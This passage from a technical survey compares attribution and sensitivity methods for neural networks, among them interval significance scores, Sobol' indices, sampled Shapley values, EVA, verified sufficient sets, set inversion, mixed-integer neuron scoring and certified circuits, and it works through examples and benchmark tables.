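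A variance limits how often large changes occur. By Markov's inequality, the chance that redrawing x₁ changes the output by 0.5 or more is at most 2V₁/0.5², or 0.27%. The actual chance is about 0.1%. Both figures depend on the assumed distribution. If the network receives inputs with x₁ above 0.999 more often in use than in the sample, the estimate is too low, but the interval bound remains valid.

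Average slopes lie between these two approaches. Sobol' and Kucherenko prove that Vᵢ is at most νᵢ/π² for uniform inputs on [0, 1], where νᵢ is the average squared derivative, which Horel and Giesecke also use in their test. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) describes screening with this bound as a low-computation substitute for estimating the Sobol' indices. Kucherenko and Song give a second upper bound, which weights each squared derivative by ½xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), and *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends the proof to general weights.

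In the rare-region example, the unweighted limit on V₁ is about 101 and the weighted limit is about 0.25, while the true value is 0.00033. But both limits are averages that the user must estimate, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover estimates from a finite sample. When the samples miss the active region, both estimates are 0, which is below the true value.

Derivatives can also produce a wrong order when nothing is rare. Sobol' and Kucherenko construct a function of four inputs, each uniform on [0, 1]:

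f = Σ(xᵢ − ½) + 50·(x₁ − ½)·(x₂ − ½)⁵

The first two columns of the table give their results. The last two follow from the formula, using exact ranges for the derivatives.

| Input | Total Sobol' index | Average squared slope | Significance score | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.289 | 1.22 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| x₂ | 0.289 | 3.26 | 8.81 | 2.56 |
| x₃, x₄ | 0.237 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

x₁ and x₂ are equally important, both on average and in the worst case. The average squared slope nevertheless puts x₂ above the other three inputs combined, and its significance score is more than three times that of x₁. The slope with respect to x₂ is steep only near the ends of its range. Tighter interval arithmetic would not help, because the slope bounds are already exact. Splitting the range of x₂ would.

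### Replacing intervals with moments

To avoid the inflated scores that overestimation causes, Deussen and Naumann, in *Compression of Higher Derivative Tensors in Stochastic Significance Analysis*, replace intervals with probability distributions. They define the score of a unit v as

S(v) = σᵥ · ∂μ_y/∂μᵥ

where σᵥ is the standard deviation of unit v, and the derivative measures how the mean of the output changes when the mean of v shifts. The standard deviation replaces the width of the enclosure, and the derivative of the mean replaces the steepest slope.

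The method describes each input by its mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, then uses a Taylor series around the mean, rather than sampling, to approximate the mean and variance of every later value. In the simplest version, the mean of the output is f evaluated at the mean inputs, and its variance is the sum of (slope·σᵢ)² over the inputs. A more accurate approximation needs second and third derivatives.

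One backward pass gives all the first derivatives of a function with n inputs, but the third derivatives take n² passes of a more elaborate kind. Deussen and Naumann reduce this number by exploiting symmetry and by combining derivatives that do not overlap. In their example with six variables, symmetry alone reduces the count from 36 to 12, and using the many zeros as well reduces it to 6. A sigmoid network has few such zeros, because every unit in the first hidden layer mixes all the inputs. For 784 inputs, symmetry alone would still require about 154,000 passes.

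The result is also no longer guaranteed. In the rare-region example, the Taylor series starts at x₁ = 0.5, where the ReLU is off and all its derivatives are 0, so x₁ gets a score of 0 however many terms the series has. Opposite slopes can also cancel. For y = x² on [−1, 1], shifting the mean of x slightly from 0 hardly changes the mean of y, so the score is again 0, although x changes the output by up to 1. Deussen and Naumann had not yet implemented the method or compared it with interval scores, so it is unknown whether it would rank the units of a real network better.

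### How accurate sampled Shapley values are

Shapley estimation has improved considerably in the last two years. Witter and colleagues compared estimators on eight tabular datasets, with a budget of 40 evaluations per input. The table gives the mean squared error divided by the squared norm of the vector of true Shapley values, and the square root of that ratio.

| Estimator | Relative squared error | Square root |
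|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

Leverage SHAP improves on KernelSHAP by choosing more informative subsets. Tree MSR, which Witter and colleagues propose, first fits decision trees to the network's outputs on sampled subsets. It computes the exact Shapley values of the trees and then uses sampling only to estimate the difference between the trees and the network. The explained model was a neural network on the smaller datasets but a forest of decision trees on the larger ones, so the comparison may favour Tree MSR on the larger datasets.

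An error of 1% to 4% is relative to the whole set of values, so it is small for the most important inputs, but an input with a tiny Shapley value can have an error larger than the value itself. The bottom of the ranking, which matters most for pruning, is therefore the least reliable. Adding samples improves the ranking only slowly. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) reports that the sampled ranking approached the exact one as the number of samples grew.

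Comparisons also depend on what counts as a sample. *Shapley Values* (2025) finds that estimates from permutation sampling vary less than those from KernelSHAP for the same number of paired samples. However, with q inputs, each pair takes 2q model evaluations in permutation sampling and only 2 in KernelSHAP, so KernelSHAP does better when evaluating the model takes most of the time. *PolySHAP* (2026) improves KernelSHAP by adding interactions between inputs to its regression.

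*Adalina* (2026) shows that reaching an error ε with a failure probability of at most δ takes on the order of (n/ε²)·log(1/δ) evaluations and memory proportional to n. This is also a guarantee, but it bounds the error in estimating an average and does not limit how much an untested input can change the output.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) extend the tree approach to interactions, the effects that inputs have only in combination. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than earlier estimators, and it still worked with more than 1,000 inputs. Using sampling to correct the trees' remaining error often made the estimates worse in large problems, because the noise in the correction grows with the number of inputs and the size of the interacting groups. They recommend the correction mainly for problems with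 fewer than 30 inputs.

Interval adjoints also bound the interactions between inputs. The interaction of two inputs is the first input's marginal contribution when the second is present minus its marginal contribution when the second is absent. Both contributions lie in (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·[dᵢ], so they differ by at most the input's width times the width of its interval adjoint. If the interval adjoint is a single number, the input has no interactions anywhere in the box. The width of the interval adjoint, which Riehme and Naumann listed as a possible significance criterion, is therefore useful for bounding interactions, although it is a poor measure of influence.

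### How the computation grows

The table compares the methods on the MNIST network with 784 inputs, counted in ordinary evaluations of the network.

| Method | Evaluations | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one image | d + 1 | 785 |
| Shapley values, one image, 40 per input | 40d | 31,360 |
| Total Sobol' indices, N = 1,000 | N(d + 1) | 785,000 |
| Permutation importance, 10,000 images, one shuffle | N(d + 1) | 7.85 million |
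| Average squared slopes, one output, N = 1,000 | up to 6N | up to 6,000 |
| Significance scores, one output | about 4 | about 4 |
| Significance scores, ten outputs | about 22 | about 22 |

The figure for average slopes assumes six evaluations per gradient, the upper limit for reverse mode. It is uncertain whether 40 evaluations per input are enough for images, since Witter and colleagues tested tabular data. The interval method needs by far the fewest evaluations, but splitting the input box into a thousand pieces would raise its count to about 22,000 for ten outputs.

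Riehme and Naumann argue that sampling becomes a combinatorial problem as the number of inputs grows, which is true when searching for extremes. If an effect appears only when ten inputs all exceed 0.9, uniform sampling from [0, 1] will produce it on average once in ten billion samples. But the sampling error of an average depends on the variance and the number of samples, not directly on the number of inputs, so sampling remains practical for Shapley values and Sobol' indices in networks where interval bounds are too loose to be useful.

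Scoring hidden units widens the gap in computation. One interval backward pass scores all 1,000 hidden units of the MNIST network along with its inputs, while occlusion needs another 1,000 runs through the later layers for every image. Riehme and Naumann prefer interval adjoints for the same reason, arguing that Monte Carlo methods cannot handle intermediate variables efficiently.

Sobol' indices also lose their meaning for hidden units, because the units depend on the same inputs. If two units are copies of each other, fixing one leaves no variance in the other, so both get a total index of 0, even if the output depends entirely on them. The user can instead sample each unit independently of the rest, but the average then includes combinations of values that the network never produces.

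## Other attribution methods with guarantees

Some other attribution methods get guarantees by bounding the output directly or by calling a verifier, rather than by multiplying the width of an enclosure by a slope. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a region. These methods prove different statements, but they seldom prove the order of a ranking.

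### EVA: bounding the output while some pixels stay fixed

Suppose a network recognises a dog in an image, and every pixel may change by up to ε. If no permitted change can turn the answer into "cat" while the pixels of the head keep their values, the head matters to the decision. In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) build a ranking on this idea. Their method, EVA, takes four steps for an image of class c:

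1. Over all permitted images, compute a lower limit for the output of class c and an upper limit for the output of every other class. Any bound-propagation method can do this.
2. Subtract the lower limit from the largest of the upper limits. The result is an upper limit on the adversarial overlap, the largest lead that a rival class can gain over c.
3. Repeat the first two steps while a group of pixels u keeps its original values.
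4. Subtract the second overlap limit from the first. The difference is the score of u.

Each overlap limit is a proven bound. If the limit with u fixed is negative, no permitted change to the other pixels can alter the prediction. The score is not a proven bound, because the difference between two upper limits is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true difference.

For example, suppose two classes have outputs f₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 2 and f₂ = x₁, the actual input is (0, 0), and x₁ and x₂ can each change by up to 0.5.

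| Inputs that vary | f₁ | f₂ | Overlap limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | [1, 3] | [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.5 |
| Only x₂ | [1.5, 2.5] | 0 | −1.5 |
| Only x₁ | [1.5, 2.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | −1 |

The limit in the first row correctly proves that the prediction cannot change. But x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0.5, although x₁ raises both outputs equally and so cannot affect which class is predicted. EVA bounds the two outputs separately, so it does not account for this cancellation. Bounding f₂ − f₁ as a single output would give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.5. The score of 0.5 is half the significance score of x₂ for the same difference, because fixing x₂ at the centre of its range removes its movement in only one direction.

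EVA can also miss inputs that matter. If the rival's lead is max(x₁, x₂) − 1, varying one input can raise the lead just as far when the other is fixed. Both inputs therefore score 0, even with exact bounds. They can also score 0 in occlusion, but their significance scores are positive.

Fel and colleagues prove one result about the ranking. From a certain number of pixels onwards, the top-ranked pixels are the best possible set for building the nearest adversarial image, the closest image that changes the prediction. The proof uses the exact overlap, which EVA only bounds, and assumes that there is a single nearest image. If the rival's lead is linear and each pixel may move by ε, as in the experiments, every pixel changes in that image, so the theorem shows only that the set of all pixels is optimal.

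### How well EVA ranks pixels

Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large set of photographs. They divided each image into a 12-by-12 grid and scored the cells. The table shows part of the results for three measures:

- **Deletion** replaces pixels with random values, starting with the top-ranked ones, and averages the network's score for the class along the way. Lower is better.
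- **Fidelity** is the correlation between the total attribution of a random group of pixels and the drop in the class score when random values replace them. Higher is better.
- **Robustness** is the smallest change, confined to the top-ranked pixels, that alters the prediction. Lower is better.

| Method | MNIST deletion | MNIST fidelity | MNIST robustness | CIFAR-10 deletion | CIFAR-10 fidelity | CIFAR-10 robustness |
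|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.193 | 0.378 | 0.071 | 0.171 | −0.021 | 0.026 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.070 | 0.174 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.209 | 0.108 | 0.074 | 0.194 | −0.016 | 0.154 |
| Occlusion | 0.247 | 0.137 | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.105 | 0.232 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.248 | 0.133 | 0.093 | 0.196 | 0.157 | 0.385 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.260 | 0.110 | 0.061 | 0.205 | −0.003 | 0.013 |
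| EVA | 0.089 | 0.428 | 0.069 | 0.164 | 0.352 | 0.025 |

EVA did best on deletion and fidelity for both datasets. Greedy-AS did better on robustness, but it searches for adversarial images with the same attack that this measure uses. It also took 335 seconds on MNIST and 4,618 on CIFAR-10, against 1.29 and 12.7 for EVA. (One caption in the paper gives these as times for 500 explanations, another as times for 100.)

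The MNIST network had four hidden layers with 480 units in total, and the CIFAR-10 network had three convolutional layers. The bounds for both networks had to cover changes of up to 0.5 per pixel. Even the tightest analysis gave an average overlap limit of 1.55 on MNIST, well above zero. The measures therefore test whether the ranking is useful, but provide little information about how often the bounds prove that a prediction is stable.

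In an ablation, Fel and colleagues tested whether verification improves the ranking by replacing the bounds with the largest overlap among randomly sampled images. The verified version did better on deletion for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the sampled version did slightly better on robustness for both. Fidelity was higher with verification on MNIST (0.428 against 0.378) and lower on CIFAR-10 (0.352 against 0.397). The clearest advantage of verification was speed, since sampling took 11 to 15 times as long.

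They also varied the bounds on MNIST and concluded that tighter bounds give better explanations. Combining three bounding methods raised fidelity from 0.222 with plain intervals to 0.428. But one set of linear bounds did slightly worse than plain intervals on all four measures in that test, even though its average overlap limit was much lower (2.66 against 4.58).

For ImageNet, Fel and colleagues used VGG-16, a network too large for their bounds. They ran it on sampled images, recorded the smallest and largest value of each unit in the penultimate layer, and used verified bounds only to propagate these ranges through the final layer. Sampling can miss the extremes, so this hybrid version has no guarantee for the network as a whole. It came first on insertion, the reverse of deletion, and second on robustness. Fel and colleagues also rank it second on fidelity, but Grad-CAM++, a gradient method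 for convolutional networks, has a higher value in their table (0.054 against 0.048). Explaining 100 images took 6,454 seconds, about a minute each.

### Sufficient sets of inputs

A negative overlap limit with u fixed proves that fixing u alone preserves the prediction. Methods for formal sufficient explanations look for sets of inputs with this property. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) call a set of inputs sufficient if the prediction stays the same whenever these inputs keep their values and the others change by up to ε. Earlier definitions let the other inputs take any value. A sufficient set is minimal if freeing any one of its inputs makes it insufficient.

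Such a set can contradict a ranking by significance score, even when every bound is exact. Suppose a network computes y = 4x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, where both inputs range from 0 to 1, and predicts class A whenever y is at least 0. For the input (0, 1), y is 0.5.

| Input | Significance score | Is fixing this input alone sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | No: with x₁ = 0, y falls to −0.5 at x₂ = 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | Yes: with x₂ = 1, y is at least 0.5 for every x₁ |

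The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₂}, although x₁ scores four times as high. The score counts every change x₁ can cause, in either direction and from any starting point. For this prediction, x₁ is already at the bottom of its range, so changing it can only move y further from the threshold. When EVA uses the same box, its scores match the sufficient set, with 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

Significance scores can still prove that a set is sufficient. If the output's distance from the threshold exceeds the summed scores of the free inputs, no combination of their values can change the class. In the example, this test fails for {x₂} because the distance is 0.5 and the summed score is 4. The interval adjoint does prove that {x₂} is sufficient, because it shows that the slope with respect to x₁ is always positive, so raising x₁ from 0 cannot lower y.

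The usual search for a minimal set starts with all inputs fixed and tries to free them one at a time. It frees an input if the verifier proves that the remaining fixed inputs are still sufficient. The order affects the result. At (1, 1) in the example, either input alone is sufficient, so the search keeps whichever it tries last. Bassan and colleagues start with the inputs to which the output is least sensitive, since these are most likely to be freed. Significance scores could supply this order. Because the verifier checks every step, a poor order would produce a larger set but would not weaken the guarantee.

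Verification is NP-complete, and the search needs one verification query per input, so Bassan and colleagues first try each query on a smaller network. To build it, they remove some hidden units and add each removed unit's enclosure, multiplied by its outgoing weights, to the biases of the next layer. In the two-layer network from Kichler and colleagues, removing h₃ this way changes the output's bias from 0.218 to the interval [0.321, 0.532]. Midpoint replacement would add a single number to the bias instead of an interval.

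The smaller network's output is an interval that contains the original network's output, so any set of inputs that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a query cannot be resolved on the smaller network, the search looks for a counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the counterexample changes the original network's prediction, this proves that the input must stay fixed. Otherwise, the search restores another 10% of the hidden units and tries again.

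The table compares the verified search, which always returns a sufficient set, with Anchors and SIS, two methods that look for sufficient sets by sampling. It gives the share of Anchors and SIS sets that were sufficient, and the verified search's average time per image. GTSRB is a set of photographs of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Permitted change ε | Anchors | SIS | Verified search, full network | Verified search, smaller networks first |
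|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 25% | 22% | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 3% | 0% | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 17% | 6% | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

The MNIST network had seven hidden layers of 200 sigmoid units, and the CIFAR-10 network had about 4.2 million weights. Even with the smaller networks, the search took almost three hours for a traffic sign. The sets of fixed pixels are also large, given how small the permitted changes are. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, the new search kept an average of 204 of the 784 pixels fixed, compared with 409 for the search on the full network.

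*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times over previous algorithms on small fully connected networks. For larger convolutional networks, verifiers often cannot decide whether an input can safely vary, so the paper proposes a weaker definition of an explanation. Under the standard definition, such an input stays fixed and makes the explanation larger, even if the network ignores it. The new definition lets undecided inputs vary along with those already proved harmless, and its explanations take a fraction of the time to compute.

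### Set inversion

A sufficient set explains one prediction, whereas Adam and Likas (2023) look for all the inputs that lead to a given decision in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*. They use SIVIA, an algorithm that Jaulin and Walter introduced in 1993 to find every input that a function maps into a chosen output interval.

SIVIA computes an enclosure of the output over a box. If the enclosure lies inside the chosen interval, the whole box belongs to the solution, and if the two do not overlap, none of it does. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the box and repeats the test on the pieces, until the undecided ones are small enough to leave. For y = 4x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and the condition that y is at least 0, three cuts give:

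| x₁ | x₂ | Enclosure of y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | [1.5, 4.5] | All class A |
| [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 2.5] | All class A |
| [0.25, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 2] | All class A |
| [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] | Undecided |

These four boxes already describe how the inputs affect the decision. The first row proves that x₁ ≥ 0.5 guarantees class A for any x₂. The first two rows together prove that x₂ ≥ 0.5 guarantees class A for any x₁. Neither input is necessary for class A, but each can change the decision when the other is low.

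The accepted boxes lie entirely inside the true solution set, and together with the undecided boxes they cover all of it. Overestimation can leave more boxes undecided, but it cannot put a box in the wrong group. Adam and Likas point out that their approach uses no gradients. Like interval splitting, the approach needs so many boxes that it is practical only for networks with few inputs.

### Scoring hidden units by optimisation

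EVA, sufficient sets and set inversion all concern inputs. *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* scores hidden units, by solving an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a score s between 0 and 1, and its value becomes

ReLU(z − (1 − s)·U)

where z is the unit's weighted sum and U is an upper limit on z, if that limit is positive. A score of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, and lower scores weaken it. If z is 2 and U is 2.1, a score of 0.5 reduces the unit's value to 0.95.

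The solver chooses all the scores together. It minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one that favours low scores and one that penalises wrong classifications. A binary variable records whether each ReLU is on for each training example. The scores are the same for all examples, so a unit can score low only if the network can do without it on the whole sample. Unlike significance scores, these scores account for how removals interact.

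The method uses interval arithmetic only to compute the limits on z from a small box around each training example. These limits help the solver by excluding impossible values. But they are computed for the original network, and weakening one unit can push a later one beyond its limit. Suppose a = 1 and the next unit computes 3 − 2a = 1, with its upper limit U close to 1. Setting a to 0 would raise this sum to 3, which exceeds U, so the constraints rule out the removal even if it would not change any classification.

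If the solver finishes, it proves that no other permitted choice of scores has a lower loss on the chosen examples. The proof does not cover other inputs, even ones close to those examples. The tests included fully connected networks with up to 400 hidden units and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. For VGG-16, small auxiliary networks made it possible to score each layer separately, but the layers' scores are then not guaranteed to be jointly optimal.

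### Certified circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole while the remaining units take constant values. Researchers usually check this on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove it for continuous regions instead. They define two guarantees:

- **Input robustness.** For every input in small boxes around the chosen examples, the output of the circuit differs from that of the network by at most δ. The removed units have fixed values, such as zero.
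- **Patching robustness.** For each chosen example, the difference stays within δ when the removed units take any values that they can jointly have for inputs in a given region.

Hadad and colleagues check input robustness by joining the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and bounding the difference between their outputs. Their search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes a component whenever the verifier proves that the rest still meets the guarantee.

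The table compares this search with one that tests the circuit only on the examples, three images at a time. The components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. TaxiNet is a dataset of runway images for steering aircraft.

| Dataset | Components in the network | Size, sampled | Size, verified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
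| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

All the verified circuits are robust by construction, and they need only one to three more components on average. Sampling took less than a second, while proving patching robustness took up to 5,409 seconds on CIFAR-10. Only 33% of the CIFAR-10 circuits found with average values as constants had patching robustness.

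The guarantee for the classifiers covers only the raw output of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 on GTSRB. The other outputs may change by any amount, so a certified circuit can still predict a different class. The guarantee also covers only small input regions. When Hadad and colleagues widened the permitted change per pixel on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

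A circuit may also contain units it does not need. In one example from the paper, removing any one of three components breaks the circuit, but removing two of them together does not. This cannot happen if adding components never breaks a valid circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove this property for circuits with both guarantees, provided that the values units take for different inputs can be combined freely. Real networks seldom meet this condition, since two units that copy the same input can never differ. The property also holds if the patched values may be any combination from the units' enclosures, because a unit restored to the circuit then computes a value that was already permitted.

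Significance scores can certify a circuit with far less computation, because one interval analysis replaces a verifier query for every component. The circuit has both guarantees if the scores of the removed units add up to at most δ and the constants come from the units' enclosures. With loose bounds, however, this method would probably certify much larger circuits.

The table sets these methods beside the significance score.

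| Method | Statement proved | Region covered | Hidden units scored? | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance score | Moving a unit within its enclosure changes the output by at most the score | Whole input box | Yes | 3,072 inputs and 1,000 hidden units |
| EVA | Upper limit on a rival class's lead while chosen pixels stay fixed | Changes of up to ε around one image | No | CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional layers |
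| EVA, hybrid version | None for the whole network | Sampled changes around one image | No | VGG-16 |
| Sufficient sets | The prediction cannot change while the chosen inputs stay fixed | Changes of up to ε around one input | No | CIFAR-10 network with 4.2 million weights |
| Set inversion | Every input in an accepted box gives the chosen output, and none in a rejected box does | Whole search box | No | Classifiers for well-known benchmarks |
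| Mixed-integer scores | No permitted scores give a lower loss | Chosen training examples only | Yes, from 0 to 1 | LeNet-5 jointly, VGG-16 layer by layer |
| Certified circuits | The circuit's output stays within δ of the network's | Small boxes around a few examples | Only as kept or removed | CIFAR-10 network with 72 filters |
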